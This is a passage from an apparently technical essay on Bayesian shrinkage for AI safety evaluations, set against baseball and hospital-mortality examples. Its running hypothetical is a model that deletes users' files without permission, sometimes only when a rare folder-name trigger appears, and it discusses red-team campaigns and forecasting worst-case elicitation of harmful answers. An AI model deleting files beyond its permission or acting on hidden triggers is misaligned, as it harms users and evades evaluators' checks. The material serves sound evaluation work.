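A wider prior is a poor remedy because, as Pericchi and Pérez point out, it reduces shrinkage for all players in equal proportion. The ordinary players then lose much of the benefit, and the method still does not distinguish Clemente from them.

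In the AI example, the prior fitted to the 20 categories, Beta(0.5, 2499.5), gives the group average a weight of only 0.2. Even so, shrinkage makes the estimate for a dangerous category less accurate on average once its true rate exceeds about 13 per 10,000. At a true rate of 50 per 10,000, the estimate would average about 40, and its typical error would rise from 7 to 11. If the dangerous category is less extreme, shrinkage can still reduce the total squared error across all 20 categories. At a true rate of 20 per 10,000, shrinkage raises that category's expected squared error by about 6, but if the other 19 categories all have a true rate of 2 per 10,000, it lowers their combined expected squared error by about 14.

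### Hospital Compare and the least-tested groups

The shrinkage weight depends on sample size, so the estimates for groups with the least data move the most. This causes systematic error if those groups also tend to have unusual rates.

Shrinkage was the central issue in a long dispute over Hospital Compare, a website on which Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, published hospitals' death rates. The estimates came from a hierarchical logistic model that drew every hospital's effect from one normal distribution, so a hospital with few patients got an estimate close to the national average. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) objected that such hospitals typically perform worse than average and that the model underestimated the difference.

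A hospital with three heart-attack patients has too few to check its mortality estimate, but researchers can check the estimates for hundreds of such hospitals together. George, Ročková, Silber and colleagues (2015) did this in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*. They fitted the model to two years of heart-attack admissions and used it to predict deaths in the next six months. The 747 lowest-volume hospitals had each treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years. Together they had 1,302 such patients in the test period, and the researchers matched each one with five similar patients at the busiest hospitals.

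| Deaths within 30 days | Low-volume hospitals | Similar patients at high-volume hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted by Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted after adding volume to the model | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The actual difference was 8.5 percentage points, but Medicare's model predicted 1.5. George and colleagues consider whether the average risk at small hospitals was "a discovery or an assumption" and conclude that it was a mistake. They also criticize the common belief that shrinkage can do no harm. The James–Stein guarantee holds only in a very special setting.

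Surgery data show the same pattern. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) studied 115,084 aortic valve replacements at 1,166 hospitals. At hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, 1.90 times as many patients died as their health predicted, but after shrinkage the median ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 1.02. When the researchers instead shrank each hospital's ratio towards those of hospitals with similar numbers of cases, the medians no longer differed significantly from the observed ratios.

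The same study partly supports Medicare's method. Hospitals with at least 25 cases, the minimum for public reporting, usually got the same star rating either way. Glance and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't distort ratings above that cutoff. But a star rating mostly reflects how a hospital compares with others, so it can be right even when the estimated death rate is wrong. At hospitals with 25 to 49 cases, deaths were still 1.37 times the expected number, while the median shrunken ratio was 0.98.

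The disagreement was over whether a hospital's mortality estimate should depend on its volume. The link between volume and deaths was not really in doubt. *Hospital volume and 30 day mortality three common medical conditions* (Ross, Normand and Wang, 2010), which also used hierarchical models on Medicare data, found lower mortality at busier hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

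*Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg et al., 2012), a review that Medicare commissioned from a committee of statisticians, defends hierarchical models and gives three reasons for caution about using patient volume as a predictor. A good small hospital would be rated worse because of other small hospitals' records. Low volume can result from poor care, if patients and doctors learn to avoid a hospital, so it isn't an independent predictor of quality. And the higher death rates at small hospitals could mean that the model underestimates how sick their patients are.

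Ash and colleagues neither endorsed nor rejected volume as a basis for shrinkage, but they made it a top priority to evaluate group values that depend on hospital characteristics. They saw a strong case for using the number of beds, which doesn't change with a hospital's recent results. George and colleagues later found that bed numbers were also strongly associated with mortality. This finding weakens the second objection but not the third, because an unrecorded difference between patients could affect both comparisons.

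An estimate can't be unfair to a behavior category, although it might cause a developer an unnecessary delay. It matters more to an evaluator why a category has so little data. Tests of file deletion need a realistic file system and someone to check what happened to it, so evaluators may run fewer of them than tests of flattery. The behaviors that are hard to test are often the ones in which a model can do real damage. In other cases, evaluators run few tests because earlier models never failed, and then a low group value is reasonable.

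Suppose a category has a true failure rate of 20 per 10,000, ten times the average, and the evaluator uses the Beta(0.5, 2499.5) prior.

| Conversations tested | Expected failures | Weight on the group value | Average estimate (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.20 | 16.4 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.56 | 10.0 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.83 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 2.7 |

A developer who used these estimates could make the category look safer just by testing it less.

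### Averages that hide a trigger

A correct average can also hide a severe problem. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 conversations contains a particular trigger, such as a folder whose name matches a system command, and that the model deletes files without permission in half of those conversations. If it never does so otherwise, the failure rate is

1/2,000 × 1/2 = 2.5 per 10,000,

close to the average of 2 for all categories. A sample of 10,000 conversations should contain about five with the trigger and two or three deletions. With two deletions, the shrunken estimate is 2.0 per 10,000, exactly the average, and with three it is 2.8.

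As with the two models in the first section that had the same average rate, we can't use the count to distinguish this category from one in which every conversation carries a risk of 2.5 per 10,000. But a company that used such folder names throughout its systems would almost certainly lose files within ten cleanup tasks. In the five-nines study's math problems, a single number could account for most of a model's errors, which suggests that such concentration is realistically possible.

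The raw rate hides the trigger equally well, so shrinkage doesn't cause this problem, but it can hide the trigger again after someone finds it. Suppose the evaluator puts the five trigger conversations, three of which had deletions, in a separate group. With the routine prior, the estimate for that group is 3.5/2,505, or 0.14%, practically the same as the misleading estimate for the red-team campaigns. The new group needs a prior that allows for high failure rates, or enough new trials to outweigh the routine prior.

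Evaluators can often find the pattern by reading the failures. If a feature appears in 1 in 2,000 conversations, the chance that three unrelated deletions would all share it is about 1 in 8 billion. Checking more features makes a coincidence more likely, but even with 10,000 features this rare, the chance that all three deletions would share at least one is only about 1 in 800,000. Evaluators can then test the suspected trigger in twenty new conversations that contain it, which should produce about ten deletions if the explanation is right and probably none if it is wrong.

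### Too few categories above the threshold

Shrinkage also causes trouble when an evaluator counts how many categories exceed a danger threshold. Even if every estimate is the best available for its own category, the estimates as a group vary too little. By the law of total variance,

variance of true rates = variance of shrunken estimates + average posterior variance.

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after the test. Unless it is zero, the estimates vary less than the true rates. In the normal model, and in the beta model with equal sample sizes, the relationship is

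variance of shrunken estimates = (1 − w) × A.

In the example, the true rates have an estimated variance of 8, measured in squared failures per 10,000. The raw rates have a variance of 10 because they also include luck, and the shrunken estimates have a variance of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. With only 1,000 conversations per category, the variance would be 28 for the raw rates and 2.3 for the shrunken estimates.

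Suppose 1,000 categories have true failure rates drawn from the Beta(0.5, 2499.5) prior, and the danger threshold is 8 failures per 10,000. About 45 of the categories would have true rates above the threshold.

| Conversations per category | Categories truly above | Raw rates above | Shrunken estimates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45 | 48 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 155 | 8 |

In the smaller test, one failure gives a raw rate of 10 per 10,000, so every category with a failure exceeds the threshold. A shrunken estimate exceeds it only after three failures. Counting the categories whose raw rates exceed the threshold greatly overstates how many are dangerous, while counting by shrunken estimates misses most of the dangerous ones.

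A better count adds up each category's posterior probability of being above the threshold. In the smaller test, that probability is 1.8% after no failures, 13% after one and 35% after two. About 845 categories would have no failures. Each is probably safe, but together they would contain about 15 of the 45 dangerous ones. Another 16 would be among the 121 categories with one failure. The sum over all categories is about 45, as it should be when the prior is right. Ash and colleagues recommend basing hospital penalties on this kind of probability instead of on whether an estimate exceeds a cutoff.

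Hospital data show the same compression. George and colleagues found that raw death rates varied most among the smallest hospitals, while the hospital effects estimated by Medicare's model varied least among them.

A prior can also distort the estimate of the highest failure rate among the categories. *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2016) discusses Efron's 1973 observation that a prior can seem harmless for each of many unknown values and still strongly influence a summary such as their maximum. The Beta(0.5, 2499.5) prior has the weight of only 2,500 trials, yet it gives a probability of only about 1 in 90,000 that any of 20 categories has a failure rate above 0.5%. An evaluator who thinks a rate that high is possible in some category should not use this prior to estimate the highest rate.

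### Checking what the prior predicts

Bayes' rule produces an estimate even when the prior is plainly wrong, and the calculation includes no check for this error. For the 12 red-team campaigns, the routine prior gives an estimated success rate of 0.14%, with a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 0.32%. The interval looks precise, but it is far below the observed rate of 25%.

A *predictive check* tests whether the prior is consistent with the observed result. The evaluator calculates how probable a result at least as extreme as the observed one would be if the prior were right. An extremely low probability is a warning of *prior-data conflict*, meaning that the prior itself is in doubt.

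Under the routine prior, the beta-binomial formula from the hierarchical model gives a probability of about 3 in 100 million for three or more successes in 12 campaigns. The probability is about 15% under the prior fitted to campaigns in all 20 categories, which has an average success rate of 1 in 12 and a strength of 3.8 campaigns. Three successes are therefore unremarkable for campaigns, and the evaluator should keep the finding and reject the routine prior for them.

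This check can raise an alarm only if testers succeed at least once. Under the routine prior, even one success in 12 campaigns would have had a probability of about 1 in 400, which is low enough to be suspicious. No successes would have had a probability of 99.8% and raised no alarm, even though testers with a true success rate of 20% would fail in all 12 campaigns about 7% of the time.

The evaluator must also choose the right quantity to check. Ash and colleagues suggest comparing the observed spread between hospitals with the spread in data simulated from the model. This is a sensible general check, but a model could pass it while underestimating deaths at every small hospital. George and colleagues instead recommend checking predictions that would affect decisions, such as whether small hospitals are riskier as a group.

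Suppose five behavior categories have only 500 conversations each, and each has one failure. Under the Beta(0.5, 2499.5) prior, a category of this size has a 9% chance of at least one failure, so none of the five looks unusual on its own. But the probability of five or more failures across all five is about 1 in 800, so the less-tested categories probably have higher failure rates and need their own group value.

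The evaluator should fit the prior without the most extreme category and then predict that category's failures. Otherwise, its own failures widen the prior and make it look less unusual. In the example, the worst category had 12 failures. The chance that the worst of 20 categories would have at least that many is about 36% if the prior is fitted to all 20, but about 10% if it is fitted to the other 19. The lower figure justifies a closer look at the category but is too weak as evidence to establish that it is different in kind.

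The evaluator can't detect the folder-name trigger by checking the number of failures. The prior gives a 27% probability of three or more failures in 10,000 conversations, so the count looks normal. The evaluator would have to check something else, such as how many of the failures share a rare feature.

Detecting a conflict between the prior and the data also doesn't reveal its cause. The prior may describe the wrong kind of trial, the failures may be correlated, or a bug in the test environment may have produced them. Widening the prior until the conflict disappears would leave the cause unknown and weaken the estimates for every other category.

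### What shrinkage prevents

Abandoning shrinkage would cause different mistakes. Ash and colleagues describe a hospital that treated two heart-attack patients. Its true death rate is very likely between 5% and 25%, but its observed rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so every possible raw result is badly wrong.

Rankings based on raw rates have the same problem because the smallest samples tend to fill both ends of the list. A category with 1 failure in 100 conversations has a raw rate of 100 per 10,000 and ranks far above one with 12 failures in 10,000. With the Beta(0.5, 2499.5) prior, the estimates are 5.8 and 10.0 per 10,000, which reverses the order. The probability that the true rate exceeds 8 per 10,000 is about 24% for the first category and 75% for the second. If the prior is reasonable and the evaluator has time to investigate only one category, it should be the second.

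When all the samples are the same size, shrinkage towards a common value doesn't change how the categories rank. It only changes how many of them exceed a fixed threshold, and lowering the threshold can reverse this. In this case, the dispute over shrinkage is about how many false alarms to accept.

*Quality of Quality Measurement* (Glance, Li and Dick, 2016) simulated this tradeoff for heart bypass surgery. Among hospitals with 200 cases and twice the average rate of death or major complications, the hierarchical model missed 90.6% and the model without shrinkage missed 65.3%. But 38.9% of the hospitals that the unshrunk model flagged were average, compared with 5.3% for the hierarchical model. Glance and colleagues favor the hierarchical model if wrongly flagging an average hospital is worse than missing a bad one.

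A safety evaluator may well have the opposite priority, but false alarms still take time to investigate. In the imaginary test of 1,000 categories with 1,000 conversations each, the raw rates flag 155 categories, of which about 30 are truly above the threshold. The shrunken estimates flag eight, of which about five are. If each investigation takes a week, the raw rates require about five weeks for every dangerous category found, and the shrunken estimates about a week and a half. The raw rates still find six times as many dangerous categories. As with drug-safety signals, a cautious filter saves work but misses or delays some warnings. Which method is better depends on the harm that the missed categories could do and on how many weeks the evaluator can spend on investigations.

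This kind of filter is useful for a broad sample of routine conversations, which usually produces many isolated failures and no easy way to tell which ones matter. It isn't needed for a file deletion that testers can reproduce, because luck can't explain an input that makes the model delete files in half of 20 fresh runs.

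## Estimators that shrink exceptional cases less

A deletion that testers can reproduce gets more attention than most failures in a broad evaluation, so evaluators will often want to shrink 20 categories at once without hiding the unusual one. Several estimators do this by pulling ordinary categories strongly towards the shared value while letting a category far from it keep most of its own result.

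### Capping the movement

The simplest remedy is Efron and Morris's *limited translation*, which shrinks every group as usual but stops once an estimate has moved D standard errors from the group's own value. For a group above the average,

estimate = max(shrunken value, own value − D × standard error),

and the rule for a group below the average is the mirror image.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried this on their baseball data. Ordinary shrinkage had moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56 standard errors. Capping the move at 0.68 standard errors raised his prediction from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit. The predictions for the 11 players in the middle didn't change.

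The cap increases the expected total error. Efron and Morris chose it to keep 80% of the expected savings from shrinkage. It reduced the largest expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for a raw average. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports that a looser cap of one standard error gives up only about 10% of the savings and still raises Clemente's prediction to .334.

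A cap on shrinkage preserves the effects of bad luck as well as talent. Thurman Munson hit only .178 in his first 45 at-bats and .316 afterwards. Ordinary shrinkage missed his later average by 1.08 standard errors, and the tighter cap increased the miss to 1.49 because it kept his estimate closer to his misleading early average. His error was the largest under both methods.

### Priors with heavier tails

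A cap also has the odd property that a group 50 standard errors from the rest still moves by the full D. Changing the shape of the prior can avoid this. For a measurement z with variance σ², the posterior mean is

estimate = z + σ² × (slope of ln m at z),

where m(z) is the density that the prior predicts for measurements. The slope therefore controls the pull. Under a normal prior, it gets steeper in proportion to the distance from the group value. Under a double-exponential prior, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, it levels off at a constant. A Cauchy prior has tails that fall only as 1/distance², so the slope is about −2/distance and the pull fades away.

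Pericchi and Pérez fitted all three priors to the baseball data and gave them the same quartiles. With their settings, the formula gives these pulls, in standard errors.

| Distance from the group value | Normal | Double-exponential | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Clemente was only about two standard errors above the group mean, a distance at which the priors differ little. The prediction for him was .290 with the normal prior, .304 with the double-exponential and .314 with the Cauchy. Compared with the normal prior, the double-exponential reduced the mean squared error over all 18 players by 1%, and the Cauchy reduced it by 5%.

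Pericchi and Pérez also tried fully Bayesian versions, which put a heavy-tailed prior on the spread between players as well. Two of these reduced the total error by 7%, but one predicted .309 for Clemente and the other .291, which is practically the same as the original method's prediction. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a heavy-tailed model with lower total error estimates the exceptional group more accurately.

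### The horseshoe prior

Heavy tails protect the exceptional groups, but the ordinary ones still need strong shrinkage. Bhadra and colleagues argue that a prior for data with a few large effects needs a sharp spike at the group value as well as heavy tails. The *horseshoe prior* has both. It gives each group its own scale, λⱼ:

θⱼ ~ Normal(c, τ²λⱼ²), with λⱼ ~ half-Cauchy(0, 1).

Here θⱼ is the group's true value, c is the group value, τ is a scale common to all groups, and the half-Cauchy is the positive half of a Cauchy distribution. Given the scales, the shrinkage weight is

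wⱼ = σⱼ²/(σⱼ² + τ²λⱼ²),

so every group has a weight of its own. When σⱼ and τ are both 1, the prior for wⱼ is Beta(0.5, 0.5), a U-shaped curve with peaks at 0 and 1 that gave the method its name. The model expects each group to be either almost fully pooled or almost fully free, and the data determine which.

Bhadra and Polson (2026) tested this in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, using simulated surveys of 49 areas arranged in a square. They compared the horseshoe with a normal prior and with a spatial model that smooths each area towards its neighbors. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a share of the error of the raw survey estimates.

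| True differences between areas | Normal prior | Spatial smoothing | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six exceptional areas, the rest as predicted | 66% | 69% | 42% |
| Smooth changes across the map | 31% | 28% | 35% |
| Independent normal differences | 38% | 40% | 43% |

The horseshoe was clearly best when a few areas stood out and worst in the other two settings. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time in the first setting but only 87% in the second. Its advantage also depended on the size of the exceptional effects. When Bhadra and Polson set them to 1, about the size of the noise, the methods performed equally well, but at 6 the spatial model's error was 2.5 times the horseshoe's.

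On lip cancer data from 56 Scottish districts, where risk changes gradually across the map, the horseshoe predicted left-out districts slightly worse than the overall mean did. Its shrinkage weights still singled out the districts with the most unusual rates. In simulations with a few exceptional areas, ranking by these weights put a truly exceptional area above an ordinary one about 95% of the time. Evaluators could likewise use the weights to decide which behavior categories to investigate, even if they take the estimates from another model.

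The horseshoe should work well for an AI evaluation if earlier models' results accurately predict failure rates in most categories, and one or two categories fail much more often than predicted. If related behaviors fail at similar rates, a model that groups behaviors into families is probably better. With only 20 categories, the estimate of the common scale τ can collapse to zero, as it can in empirical Bayes, so Bhadra and Polson recommend giving τ its own half-Cauchy prior when there are few groups.

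Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2020), in *Shrinkage with Robustness*, give this family of priors even heavier tails by adding a logarithmic term. For an observation five standard errors from the group value, they approximate the expected squared distance between the true value and the observation as 1.24 under the horseshoe and 1.08 under their prior. It would be 1 if the prior had no influence. An improvement that small would rarely affect a safety decision.

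### Mixture priors

A mixture prior explicitly allows for the possibility that the group value doesn't apply, by giving one weight to the informative prior and another to the vague one. After seeing the data, the evaluator multiplies each weight by the probability that its prior gave to the data, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The final estimate is the average of the two posterior means, using the new weights.

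Clinical trial statisticians call this a *robust prior*. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) interprets the weight on the vague part as the probability that the older data are irrelevant. *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a trial for an inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials supported a Beta(11, 32) prior for the share of placebo patients who improve, with a mean of 26%. The researchers gave this prior a weight of 75% and a uniform prior the other 25%. If 4 of 6 new placebo patients improved, the weight on the older data would fall to 47.5% and the estimate would be 47%, compared with 31% from the older data's prior alone.

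Neuenschwander and colleagues show that the data update a fixed starting weight, so it isn't too rigid, though evaluators sometimes worry that it is. Making the starting weight uncertain changes nothing for a single group, since only its average affects the result.

For the 12 file-deletion campaigns, suppose the evaluator gives 90% weight to the routine prior, Beta(0.5, 2499.5), and 10% to a uniform prior. The uniform prior makes every count from 0 to 12 equally likely, so three successes have a probability of 1 in 13 under it, compared with about 3 in 100 million under the routine prior. Nearly all the weight therefore moves to the uniform prior, and the estimate is (3 + 1)/(12 + 2), or 28.6%. This is above the raw 25% because the uniform prior has a mean of 50%.

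One success in 12 is harder to interpret. Its probability is 0.24% under the routine prior and 7.7% under the uniform one, so the new weights are in the ratio

0.9 × 0.0024 to 0.1 × 0.077,

or 22% to 78%. The routine prior's estimate is 0.06% and the uniform prior's is 14.3%, which average to about 11%. Unlike the estimate for three successes, this one depends heavily on the starting weight.

| Starting weight on the uniform prior | Estimate after 1 success in 12 | Estimate after 3 successes in 12 |
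|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.9% | 28.6% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 28.6% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 28.6% |

A vague prior can also be too wide. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) explains that a prior spread over an enormous range gives very little probability to any particular result. The informative prior then dominates however badly it fits, a form of Lindley's paradox. In one of the paper's examples, with equal starting weights and an almost unlimited spread, the prior based on older data kept all the weight at every level of conflict with the new data.

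Something similar can happen with counts. Beta(0.01, 0.01) puts nearly all its probability very close to 0% and 100%, although it looks even less informative than a uniform prior because it counts for only 0.02 trials. Replacing the uniform prior with it at the same 10% weight lowers the estimate after one success in 12 trials from 11% to 1.7%.

Ratta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the weight and the spread together. They fix the vague prior first, then ask experts which observed result would make them think the older data equally likely to be relevant or irrelevant, and calculate the weight from the answer. An evaluator who would think so after one success in 12 should give the uniform prior a weight of 3%, which makes the estimate after that result about 7%. This question is easier to answer than asking directly for the probability that the older data are irrelevant, although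 two evaluators could still answer it differently.

The same idea works for many groups. *Basket trials* test one drug on several diseases, and some use an *exchangeable-or-not* model. Each disease has a stated probability of joining a hierarchical model with the others, and otherwise gets its own analysis. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) notes that researchers often have little or no information about this probability before the trial. An evaluator with 20 behavior categories could instead treat the probability as unknown and the same for every category. Neuenschwander and colleagues show that data from each category then affect the estimates for the others, so finding several exceptional categories makes the rest more likely to be exceptional too.

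### The estimators on the running example

The next table applies each method to four results: the single file deletion in 10,000 routine conversations, the worst category's 12 failures in 10,000, one success in 12 campaigns, and three successes in 12 campaigns. All but the last row use a prior that describes routine failure rates. The normal, double-exponential, Cauchy and horseshoe priors are on the log-odds scale. Each is centered at 1 failure per 10,000 and puts half of all categories between 0.45 and 2.2 per 10,000.

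| Method | 1 in 10,000 (per 10,000) | 12 in 10,000 (per 10,000) | 1 in 12 campaigns | 3 in 12 campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1.0 | 12.0 | 8.3% | 25% |
| Beta(0.5, 2499.5) | 1.2 | 10.0 | 0.06% | 0.14% |
| The same, capped at one standard error | 1.2 | 10.0 | 2.2% | 14% |
| Normal | 1.1 | 10.3 | 0.08% | 0.9% |
| Double-exponential | 1.1 | 11.1 | 1.8% | 18% |
| Cauchy | 1.1 | 11.2 | 4.9% | 23% |
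| Horseshoe | 1.1 | 11.4 | 5.3% | 23% |
| Mixture with 10% uniform | 1.2 | 10.0 | 11% | 28.6% |
| Beta prior fitted to campaigns | – | – | 8.3% | 21% |

(The cap uses Efron and Morris's transformation of proportions, which makes the standard error nearly the same at every rate.)

For the three successful campaigns, the beta and normal priors nearly erase the finding, while the heavier-tailed Cauchy, horseshoe and mixture priors leave it close to the raw rate. But these heavier-tailed methods only limit the damage from a badly chosen prior. They contain no information about how often campaigns usually succeed, so their estimates rely on the 12 campaigns alone. The last row uses the prior from the imagined campaigns in all 20 categories, which at least describes the right kind of trial. An evaluator who has such a prior should prefer it, perhaps with heavier tails.

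The mixture does not protect the worst routine category from shrinkage, because a uniform prior is too vague for 10,000 conversations. It makes every count from 0 to 10,000 equally likely, so 12 failures have a probability of 1 in 10,001, compared with about 1 in 200 under the routine prior. The two priors would have equal weight only at about 37 failures. A better second component for routine data would describe a plausible bad category. With 10% weight on Beta(0.5, 249.5), which has a mean of 20 per 10,000, a category with 20 failures gets an estimate of 18.8 per 10,000 instead of 16.4.

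### Why small counts are difficult

Every shrinkage method in the table gives nearly the same answer for one routine deletion. The routine prior expects about 18% of categories to have exactly one failure in 10,000 conversations, so this result doesn't suggest that file deletion is exceptional. Heavy tails can help only when the data conflict with the prior.

One success in 12 campaigns conflicts with the routine prior, but the estimates range from 0.06% to 11%. A double-exponential prior on the log-odds scale shows why estimates from small counts are so sensitive. Above the prior's center, its density falls roughly as p⁻ˢ, so multiplying it by the likelihood, pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, has much the same effect as subtracting s from the failure count k. In the table, s is 0.87, which is a small part of 12 failures, a noticeable part of three and most of one.

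A prior also needs heavier tails for counts than for normal data if it is to leave very large observations nearly unshrunk. Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2019), in *On Global-local Shrinkage Priors for Count Data*, call an estimator *tail-robust* if the gap between the estimate and the observed count shrinks to zero as the count grows. In their model, each count is Poisson, and its rate has a gamma prior with a separate scale u for each group. If the density of u falls as 1/u¹⁺ᵍ, the estimate for a very large count stays g below the count. A half-Cauchy type of tail has g = 1/2, so the estimate remains half a failure too low however large the count is.

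Removing this gap requires g = 0. But a density that falls only as 1/u has an infinite total, so it isn't a valid probability distribution. Hamura and colleagues add a logarithmic factor that makes the total finite and still lets the gap vanish.

They tested the new prior on simulated sets of 200 counts. In the setting that was hardest for an ordinary gamma prior, 5% of the true rates were unusually high. The gamma prior's 95% intervals contained those high rates only 70% of the time, compared with 91% for the new prior. With the new prior, the mean squared error fell from 5.0 to 3.0 for the high rates but rose from 0.21 to 0.26 for ordinary rates. At an observed count of 1, the two priors gave almost the same posterior distribution, so more conversations would improve the file deletion estimate far more than a prior with a better tail.

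### False findings get the same protection

A robust estimator can't distinguish a real exception from a mistake. The horseshoe limits how far the prior can move a reported figure, which Bhadra and Polson present as a safeguard against a misreported figure for one area. But this limit keeps the estimate close to the reported figure, so it offers no protection if that figure is wrong. If a mistake made a figure 10 standard errors too high, the horseshoe estimate would keep nearly all of the error, while an estimate using a normal prior with the baseball data's shrinkage weight of 0.79 would keep only about a fifth.

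If a bug in the test environment had caused all three deletions, the Cauchy prior would still put the campaign success rate at 23%. The beta prior would reduce it to 0.14%, but it would do the same if the deletions were real. Judge errors cause the same problem in routine data when they are concentrated in one category. A judge that mistook permitted deletions for unauthorized ones could produce 12 false alarms in that category, and the horseshoe would estimate 11.4 failures per 10,000. Evaluators should therefore confirm the failures before they choose an estimator that preserves them.

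## From a pooled estimate to a safety judgment

An evaluator with confirmed failures and a suitable prior still has to turn a posterior distribution into a decision. For file deletion, combining the prior fitted to the 20 categories, Beta(0.5, 2499.5), with 1 failure in 10,000 routine conversations gives a posterior of Beta(1.5, 12498.5). Its mean is 1.2 failures per 10,000 conversations, but many decisions depend on another feature of the distribution.

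### Matching the summary to the decision

The expected number of deletions is the posterior mean multiplied by the number of uses. A million conversations about files would produce 120 on average, however uncertain the rate is. Pooling changes how the expected failures are divided among categories, but here it doesn't change their total. Together, the 20 shrunken estimates predict 40 failures in another test of the same size, as many as the first test found.

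Applying a rule such as "release the model only if the failure rate is below 5 per 10,000" requires the posterior probability that the rate exceeds the limit. For file deletion, this probability is 0.6% for a limit of 5 per 10,000, 6% for a limit of 3, and 17% for a limit of 2, although the mean is below all three limits.

A customer may care most about whether any deletion happens at all. If the failure rate p were known, the chance of at least one failure in N independent uses would be

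1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at 1.2 per 10,000 and 10,000 uses, the chance of at least one deletion is 70%. But p is uncertain, so the evaluator should average the formula over the posterior, which gives 59%. The difference grows with N. For 100,000 uses, the chance of no deletions is 1 in 160,000 if the evaluator plugs in the mean, but 1 in 27 if they average. A clean run that long would therefore be only mildly surprising, and the developer shouldn't take it as proof that the model had improved.

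The formula also assumes that every use is an independent draw from all traffic, but one customer's tasks tend to resemble each other. Suppose 1 customer in 2,000 always has the folder name that triggers deletions, the model deletes files in half of that customer's tasks, and nobody else is affected. The overall rate is 2.5 per 10,000 tasks. For customers with 100 tasks each, the formula predicts that 2.5% will lose files at least once. Only 0.05% will, but each of them will lose files about 50 times.

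| Decision | Summary | File deletion |
|---|---|---|
| How many failures to plan for | Posterior mean × number of uses | 120 per million |
| Whether the rate meets a limit of 5 per 10,000 | Posterior probability of exceeding it | 0.6% |
| Whether 10,000 uses will include a failure | 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, averaged over the posterior | 59% |
| What an attacker could do with the best input | Largest elicitation probability | Not in the routine posterior |

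The average rate is irrelevant to an attacker who has found an input that works. A reproduced red-team finding gives a lower bound on the largest elicitation probability across inputs. If one input caused deletions in 10 of 20 fresh runs, its elicitation probability is above 30% with 95% confidence, so the largest must be at least that high. Estimating how much higher it might be requires extrapolation.

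### Forecasting the worst input

In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for predicting the largest elicitation probability among many queries from a much smaller test. They first estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is roughly a straight line:

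ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they extend the line to the score that only 1 query in n would exceed.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln(1/p) by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1% have at least 1 in 1,000. The factor is then 3/4, because ln 1,000 is three-quarters of ln 10,000. The forecast is 0.56% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 2.1% for the worst of 100,000. This extrapolation is sensitive to single queries. If the top 0.1% started at 1 in 500 instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 5.9%.

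To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then forecast the highest probability that a model would give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. But most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

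The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. Their tendency to overestimate is reassuring, but a developer who treated the forecast as an upper limit would still be wrong about one time in three.

These experiments are also dated, since they used Claude 3 Haiku and versions of Claude 3.5, all from 2024. They measured answers to questions, not the actions of agents with access to files. The test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. An attacker who does adapt could find a worse input than forecast for the same number of queries.

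The 10,000 routine conversations can't supply the scores for file deletion, because the model answered each one only once. An evaluator could run 1,000 cleanup tasks 100 times each, but that would take ten times as many runs as the original test. Even then, a task with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 would produce no deletions in its 100 runs about 90% of the time.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

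The best single rate to report also depends on how much worse it is to underestimate the rate than to overestimate it. If each unit of underestimation carries a loss of u and each unit of overestimation a loss of v, the posterior quantile at u/(u + v) minimizes expected loss. When the two losses are equal, this is the median, about 0.9 per 10,000 for file deletion. When underestimating is nine times as bad, it is the 90th percentile, 2.5 per 10,000, and when underestimating is 99 times as bad, it is the 99th percentile, 4.5 per 10,000. The evidence is the same in all three cases, so an evaluator who reports 4.5 should say that it includes a margin for caution, because someone later in the process may otherwise add a second margin.

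For a release decision, Kaur's evidence threshold is equivalent to releasing the model only if the posterior probability that it is unsafe is below

1/(1 + L),

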